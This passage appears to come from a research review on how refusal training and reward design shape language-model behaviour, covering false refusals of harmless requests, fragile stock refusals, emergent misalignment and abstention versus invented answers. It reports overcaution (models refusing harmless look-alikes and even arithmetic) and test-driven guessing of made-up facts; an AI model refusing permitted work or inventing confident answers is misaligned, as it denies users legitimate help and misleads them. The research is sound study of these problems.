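Refusal training can also make a model refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from the training data, removed only the harmful part, and called what remained a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and get the documents legally.

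They then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the words but kept every object and action, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number of them. At level 3, the filing cabinet request became a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The researchers trained two models to refuse harmful requests, and included ordinary instructions with helpful answers in the training data. They used ordinary SFT on a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to remove its refusals. They trained Llama 2's chat model to refuse even after a short, agreeable opening. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

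| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals fell as the requests became less like the training data, mostly between levels 2 and 3, where the rate dropped 31 points in Llama 2 and 19 points in Llama 3. Llama 2's drop was larger partly because it already refused fewer level 3 than level 2 requests before refusal training. Subtracting the earlier rates gives the increase that the training caused, which shrank by 19 points in Llama 2 and 18 points in Llama 3 between those levels.

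The decline looks gradual, since many refusals remained even at level 3. The larger drop at level 3 may only reflect a larger change in wording, because that level set no limit on how much the rewriter could remove. With only four unevenly spaced levels, there could still be a sudden drop somewhere between levels 2 and 3, or beyond level 3.

When the researchers left the ordinary instructions out of training, the Llama 3 model refused at least 96% of the harmless requests at every level. Whether refusals stay close to the safety data therefore depends heavily on the other training examples.

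### When a model refuses to do arithmetic

The choice of harmless training examples affects how the model responds even to requests that have nothing to do with harm. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They used either Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or a small set built from the refusal triggers as harmless data. The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused, and the last shows the percentage of harmful requests that it did not refuse.

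| Training | Chat | School mathematics | Database questions | Harmless look-alikes | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| SFT, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| SFT, trigger set | 21.1 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 0 | 2.1 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger set | 4.4 | 0 | 1.3 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

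The model refused none of the school mathematics problems before supervised fine-tuning with Alpaca and nearly all of them afterward. This is the clearest case here of refusal training breaking an ability on inputs unlike the safety data. It may have happened because Alpaca's general instructions gave the model little practice at answering mathematics problems while it was learning to refuse. The same training made a Qwen model refuse only 30% of the problems.

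Unlike fluent invention, this failure is visible to the user, who gets a refusal instead of a sum. It is also unlikely in a commercial model, because developers include plenty of mathematics in post-training.

In this experiment, reinforcement learning did not make the model refuse mathematics, perhaps because it trains on the model's own responses and includes a KL penalty. But when the harmless data came from Alpaca, it still made the model refuse nearly all the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

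The trigger set helped limit refusals in ordinary chat, although it had only 248 examples compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. Its similarity to the harmful requests was important. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers in the SFT data with level 2 rewrites, refusals rose from 21% to 55%, and with level 3 rewrites they rose to 60%.

### Why refusals spread

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain false refusals by how a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another. Let z(x) be the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens after prompt x, and G the gradient of the training loss with respect to those scores. A step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η ∇z(x)ᵀ G. To a first approximation, the scores after a different prompt x′ then change by

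Δz(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) G, where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

K measures how similar the two prompts are for the purposes of training. If K is large, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. If K is close to zero, training on x has little effect on x′.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. As training went on, the models refused both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes more often. The researchers estimated K for 25 prompts of each kind, using only the first token of the response, and found high similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes throughout training. Ordinary SFT therefore did little to help the model distinguish them.

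They also measured the total probability the model gave to a list of refusal openings. For an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, this probability reached about 10% early in training, although the model still answered. A gradual rise like this could make the model switch suddenly to refusing a single prompt, even if its average refusal rate over many prompts rose gradually.

If models refuse harmless prompts because they represent them much like harmful ones, reducing that similarity should prevent false refusals. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues trained the models to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently. This raised the share of prompts answered on OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless look-alikes, from 34% to 71% for the larger Qwen model and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two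 percentage points. Adding the look-alikes to the ordinary training data helped less, raising Qwen's share to 53% and leaving Llama's at 59%. Both methods used look-alikes, but the one that separated them from harmful prompts worked better, which supports the idea that similarity causes false refusals.

The separation had mixed effects on knowledge tests. Llama lost 6 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, while the larger Qwen model gained 8 on ARC-Challenge, another science test. All the models were trained on the same safety data, so these changes come from the extra training stage, not from learning to refuse.

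False refusals and correct ones may depend on the same weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the result on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, all of which the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored 19 correct refusals but also 11 false ones. Copying the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, restored 5 correct refusals and no false ones.

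In a second pair of models, copying the feed-forward layers led to 21 correct refusals and no false ones, but the researchers tested only five harmless prompts. This pair also isolates the effect of safety training less well. The safety-trained model came from Meta's tuned Llama and the other was the base model, so the copied weights carried the effects of all of Meta's post-training.

Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward layers in blocks of four. In five of six trials, adding another block sometimes reduced the number of correct refusals. Adding more safety-trained weights therefore doesn't always make a model refuse more, so refusal may not change smoothly as safety training alters the network.

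### Stock refusals as an isolated pattern

Refusals can also fail when harmful requests are phrased differently from those in the safety data. These experiments do not show whether refusals fail gradually as the phrasing becomes less similar, because they did not test harmful requests at finely spaced distances from that data. The steep edge of the safety basin does not show this either, because it concerns changes to a model's weights.

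In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are fragile because they form a pattern with few connections to the rest of what a model can say. They gave two tuned models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary prompts and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening appeared in over 20% of replies to harmful prompts and about 1% of replies to ordinary ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to the harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information".

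They then trained models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a safe response written for each prompt. The models learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally quickly. Within about 100 training steps, they reproduced either one almost perfectly, even on new harmful prompts. A model can therefore learn a fixed refusal much as it would any arbitrary string.

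Gradient size, which measures how strongly a training example pushes on the weights, followed the same pattern. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and only 7.3 for the responses written for each prompt. Those responses were closer to what the model would already write, but they also differed from the stock refusals in length and detail. Zhang and colleagues note that the gradients cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

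An isolated pattern might be easy to overwrite. After safety training with stock refusals, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 41.9% of the prompts in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests used in the safety basin experiments. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples raised that rate to 79.8%, an increase of 38 points. The increase was 26 points for a model whose safety training used safe responses written for each prompt. These results show how well refusals survive further training. They aren't evidence of how refusals fail when the input changes, because the prompts were the same before and after.

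Replacing stock refusals does not always reduce false refusals. Zhang and colleagues found about as many with tailored responses as with stock ones, but Kim and Kim found far fewer when they used explanations. The difference may come from the training mix, since Zhang and colleagues used nine harmless examples for every harmful one and Kim and Kim used four in their main experiment. It may also come from Kim and Kim's strict judge, which counted disclaimers as refusals.

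### Whether learning to refuse changes what a model gets wrong

Some experiments measure accuracy before and after a separate round of safety training. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering, using the same prompts from the STAR-1 safety dataset for both methods. They also tried SFT on other datasets, including R2D-R1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns cover standard and competition mathematics.

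| Safety training | Refusals, AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 51% | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 58% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 43% | 51.8% | 91.7% | 60.1% |

SFT on STAR-1 made the model refuse more harmful requests without much effect on accuracy. SFT on R2D-R1 barely increased refusals but lowered accuracy on every test, so the loss of accuracy can't simply result from refusing more. Both datasets contain long written reasoning as well as safe answers, so training on R2D-R1 could have changed how the model reasons.

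The R2D-R1 model lost 14 points on competition mathematics and 5 on standard problems, which might suggest a steeper decline as problems get harder. The gap was much smaller in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which lost 7 and 5 points respectively. Harder problems are also not necessarily less familiar.

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores in both models and generally preserved accuracy. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is the better method for safety training. But their reward came from a general-purpose model of human preferences, which may have rewarded good reasoning as well as safe answers. The advantage may therefore come partly from the reward rather than the training method.

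A model can also refuse more often without becoming less accurate when it does answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked 26 models questions from public opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For each country and question, they scored the model's answer as

score = 1 − | model's answer − average human answer | / range of the scale

On 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, refusals rose at each stage of Olmo 3 32B's post-training.

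| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score on the questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled while the score rose slightly and then held steady. But the model answered a different set of questions at each stage. If it tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, its score could have held steady even as it became less accurate.

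Zahraei and colleagues partly address this by looking at the probabilities that models gave to the permitted answers when refusing. Across the models, these implied answers scored 0.718, against 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. The researchers infer that safety training blocks knowledge without erasing it. The difference is small, and the implied answer to any one question could change when they relabelled the options, so they rely only on averages.

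These results also don't isolate the effect of refusal training. Refusals nearly doubled during RLVR, although the Olmo 3 developers list no safety category among the prompts for that stage. Matching a survey average, which describes what people believe or value, is also different from recalling an obscure fact.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of refusals. It compares ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version trained on data without safety queries or refusals. When researchers fine-tuned either version on incorrect answers in a narrow area, it began to behave harmfully in unrelated areas too. Refusal training made no meaningful difference to how far this spread.

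Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, because the helpful-only version was also rewarded in training for answering every request. The comparison also tests how models respond to training on bad data, whereas a model that fails on an unfamiliar question has had no such training.

No published study appears to measure how refusal training alone changes a model's factual errors as questions become less familiar. Some experiments vary the safety data but measure refusals or scores on standard tests. Others measure factual errors, but after some other kind of training. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the reverse question of how making a model more factual affects its refusals.

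## How training targets decide whether a model invents or abstains

Fine-tuning can teach a model what kind of response to give even when it can't teach the answer. Suppose a training example pairs a question about where an obscure painter was born with the correct town. If nothing in pretraining connects the painter with the town, the model can't work out the answer. But it can lower its loss by learning that questions like this get the name of a town. When a user asks where another painter was born, and the model has no information about that painter, it names a town.

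Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this explanation. If a model can't tell its unfamiliar training examples apart, the best it can do is learn one distribution of responses, P, for all of them. Training favours the P that minimises

Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the training target for unfamiliar example i and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this P a "blind guess". They predicted that a model would drift towards it as questions became less familiar.

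### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a base model, fine-tuned on TriviaQA and on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. The measure of a TriviaQA question's unfamiliarity was how many of 12 answers sampled from the base model were wrong, and a question with more than six wrong answers counted as unfamiliar. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so only their distance from the pretraining data varied.

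Two models were trained on MMLU questions. In the first model's training data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The second model learned this split because it lowers the training loss. When the answer is always B or C, an even split over four letters gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per example, while an even split over B and C gives only ln 2, or 0.69.

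For TriviaQA, they trained three models on the same questions with different responses.

| Training responses | What happened as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | No change in how often the model abstained |

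The base model, the questions and the training method were the same each time. Only the responses differed, so they must have caused the difference in behaviour. Comparing a released base model with its tuned version can't establish cause, because the two differ in far too many ways. The third model also rules out the simpler explanation that a model abstains when it lacks knowledge as long as its training data contains enough abstentions.

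Safety fine-tuning pairs refusals with harmful requests, whether or not the model knows the answer. If Kang and colleagues are right, these refusals should do little to teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, though their experiment included no safety data.

Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the models guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining cost nothing, they abstained more. Under the second scheme, a model with probability q of being right gains by answering only if

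2q − 3(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 0.6.

In both kinds of training, the change grew as questions became less familiar. Kang and colleagues note that their explanation covers completely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. It therefore predicts how a model responds once questions are completely unfamiliar, but not how abruptly its responses change as questions become less familiar.

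### When the reward model lacks the knowledge

Reward models drift in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. A reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including false ones, if all its unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and low scores if they were all incorrect. RLHF with a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers highly could reward a language model for inventing facts that the reward model can't check.

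To prevent this, they trained a "conservative" reward model on text from Llama 2 itself. Most of what Llama 2 writes about subjects its training data covered poorly is false, so the reward model learns to give low scores to text on those subjects. They also trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5. They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries.

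| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The SFT model described *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward called it a series of short films with puppets. Its answers on unfamiliar subjects were vaguer, but at every level of unfamiliarity they contained at least as many true facts as the SFT model's and far fewer false ones.

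Some of this gain may instead have come from the conservative reward model being better at judging familiar text. It was trained on Llama 2's own writing, which it also had to score, while the standard reward model was trained on another model's writing.

### How a model recognises an unfamiliar name

To abstain selectively, a model needs some internal sign that a subject is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into a few directions from a large learned set. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

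Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, the best "unknown" direction was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the film title "20 Angry Men", but not on LeBron James or "12 Angry Men". The "unknown" directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

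The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, but changing the directions' strength also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, and removing that direction from the weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues infer that tuning reuses a mechanism built during pretraining. Google did include examples in Gemma 2's tuning that encouraged the model to decline such questions.

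This fits Kang and colleagues' results. If a base model already has an internal signal for unfamiliar names, fine-tuning only has to link that signal to a response, which could be "I don't know" or an invented date of birth. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where signals for known names suppress a default refusal.

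Recognition could be gradual even though the directions seem to switch on and off. The autoencoder sets any activity below a threshold to zero, so even a signal that rose smoothly would appear to switch on suddenly. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, the cases where a gradual change would show.

### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' own tests encourage models to invent answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

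"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented facts, such as wrong birthdays, to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but most tests don't reward this. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

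This shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much the benchmarks influence training. The link is most direct in RLVR, where a program often rewards answers the same way the benchmarks do. In RLHF, the pressure to guess comes from human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. None of this pressure is specific to safety training.

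### When a sudden switch is the safe behaviour

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining scores 0, the expected score for answering is

q − c(1 − q)

where q is the chance of being right. This is positive when

q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0, the model should always guess. With c = 3, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

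Suppose c is 3 and the model's chance of being right falls steadily as questions get stranger.

| Level of shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected score for answering | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Best choice | Answer | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions if the model always answers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
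| Wrong answers per 100 questions if it makes the best choice | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Between levels 2 and 3, the chance of being right falls by only 10 points, but the abstention rate jumps from 0 to 100%. If abstentions counted as failures, the failure rate would rise by 80 points in that step. The failure rate of a model that always guessed would never rise by more than 10 points per step, so by that measure the model would appear to degrade much more gracefully. But it would give 100 wrong answers over the 400 questions, compared with 30 for the model that abstains.

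The switch also makes the model withhold 130 answers at levels 3 and 4 that would have been right. A user who can easily check answers might prefer to have them. A penalty of 3 suits someone for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

The benefit depends on the model's confidence estimates being accurate. If those estimates were 0.2 too high at levels 3 and 4, the model would answer every question and the protection would disappear. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted show that tuned models are often overconfident. A realistic test would also mix easy and hard questions at each level, which would smooth the average abstention rate.

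### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Telling a model the threshold during training did not work at first. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a random threshold in each prompt and penalized mistakes accordingly. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when told that mistakes carried no penalty.

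He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame the training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses are right and earn 1, and half are wrong and earn −c. The normalized rewards are +1 and −1 whatever the value of c, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

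He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics and general knowledge, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When told to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, only slightly less than the 58.2% for a model trained with ordinary RLVR.

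The model still fell short of the 90% accuracy it was asked for, and it did much worse on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its accuracy there was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level, compared with 39 for the ordinary model. It seems to have answered fewer questions, since it lost only half as many points for wrong answers, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable. He et al. attribute errors on such questions mainly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model few answerable questions to pick out.

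They also raised the requested accuracy on competition mathematics in one-percentage-point steps, going slightly beyond the range used in training. The abstention rate rose steadily, without a sudden change. The questions stayed the same as the instruction changed, so this doesn't show how the model would respond to increasingly unfamiliar questions.

Wu and colleagues had more success training the model to state its confidence. If p is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

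2pv − p²

If the model reports confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. After training only on mathematics, the model's calibration error on SimpleQA was about as low as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much larger. This is encouraging evidence that calibration carries over to other subjects, but a small model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, so it could get a low calibration error by reporting low confidence every time.

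### Rewarding a safe fallback

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards success with 1, a safe fallback with c and an error with 0. The fallback can be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. With these rewards, a model should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on a different scale. For example, when c is 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each reward and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for success, 0 for the fallback and −3 for an error.

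Standard reinforcement learning often failed to learn the rule. In a maze where an agent could look for the goal or retreat to a safe square, two common algorithms with c = 0.4 soon produced an agent that always retreated. Arora and colleagues show that the training signal shrinks as one outcome comes to dominate, so an agent that nearly always retreats gets almost no push to try again. They therefore maximised

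(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps up the pressure to attempt the task.

This objective also changes how suddenly the model should give up. Suppose the model attempts a problem a fraction a of the time and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Then p_S is aq and p_E is a(1 − q), and the objective is highest at

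a = (1 − c) / (1 − q)

or at a = 1 if q is at least c. Here is the result for c = 0.75 and the same four levels as before.

| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, ordinary expected reward | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attempts, logarithmic objective | 100% | 100% | 83% | 63% |
| Errors, ordinary expected reward | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Errors, logarithmic objective | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

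With the logarithmic objective, the model shifts to abstaining gradually rather than suddenly, but at the two hardest levels it makes errors that a sudden switch would have prevented. A model could do better if it could tell which of its attempts were going wrong. Arora and colleagues' trained models sometimes did this, abstaining after an intermediate result failed a check.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with five values of c, each matched to an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, moving from the least to the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the model always answered at the least cautious setting, it solved about 21% of the problems there. At the most cautious setting, it would then have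 solved about 18%, abstained on about 73%, and been wrong on about a third of those it answered.

In Minesweeper, a fallback reward sometimes raised the success rate. The model had to uncover every safe cell on a small board within a limited number of turns, and running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as a fallback. A model trained without a fallback reward won 67.4% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 17.0%. Its errors were concentrated in the last turns, when a risky move was often its only remaining chance of a reward. With c at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and made such errors in 6.0%. With c at 0.25, it won 66.0% and made such errors in 13.4%.

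Arora and colleagues also tested the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, whose questions come from subjects such as history, medicine and moral dilemmas. Many are unanswerable because they leave out necessary information or contain a false premise. The model's F1 score, which is high only if it abstains on most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen's own tuned model of the same size scored 0.590.

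The change of subject is real, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the whole set. The benchmark also counts it as a mistake to abstain on an answerable question that is too hard for the model, which penalizes a model trained to abstain in that case. And because the questions don't become progressively more unfamiliar, the test can't show whether abstention increases as the shift grows.

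### Limiting how far preference training goes

When Huang and colleagues told a tuned Llama model to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept only 65% of its correct answers. Because instructions alone did so little, they changed DPO.

DPO tries to widen the preference margin, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better response than that of the worse one. If m is that margin multiplied by the constant β, the loss is −log σ(m). It falls as m grows but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen the margin further. If neither response draws on anything the model knows, it can still widen the margin by becoming more certain. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it:

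−log σ( min(m, M) )

Once m passes M, the example has no further effect on the weights. They set M lower where the starting model was less certain.

In what they call a stress test, they trained a Mistral model with both versions for up to ten passes over the same data. The table counts confident errors (confidence of 0.95 or more) on the same 22,267 questions as before.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
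|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The reduction was only 2.4% after one pass and was largest, at 35.3%, after eight, when standard DPO had already done considerable damage. The ceiling therefore mainly prevents harm from excessive training and does little about the confident errors present after the first pass.

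This method didn't lower the model's scores on the general tests that Huang and colleagues ran. MMLU accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 61.8% after standard DPO, and the model also did slightly better on school mathematics. But its expected calibration error rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, while its accuracy stayed the same. The model was probably becoming more confident overall even as fewer wrong answers exceeded 0.95 confidence, so a filter set at 0.90 might benefit less.

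The ceiling made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, whose margins had not grown out of control under standard DPO. These totals combine many questions about obscure subjects with questions about familiar ones, so they don't show whether the ceiling helps more as subjects become less familiar. The ceiling also doesn't teach a model to abstain. It can lower the model's confidence in a wrong answer, but that helps only if a person or a program acts on the warning.
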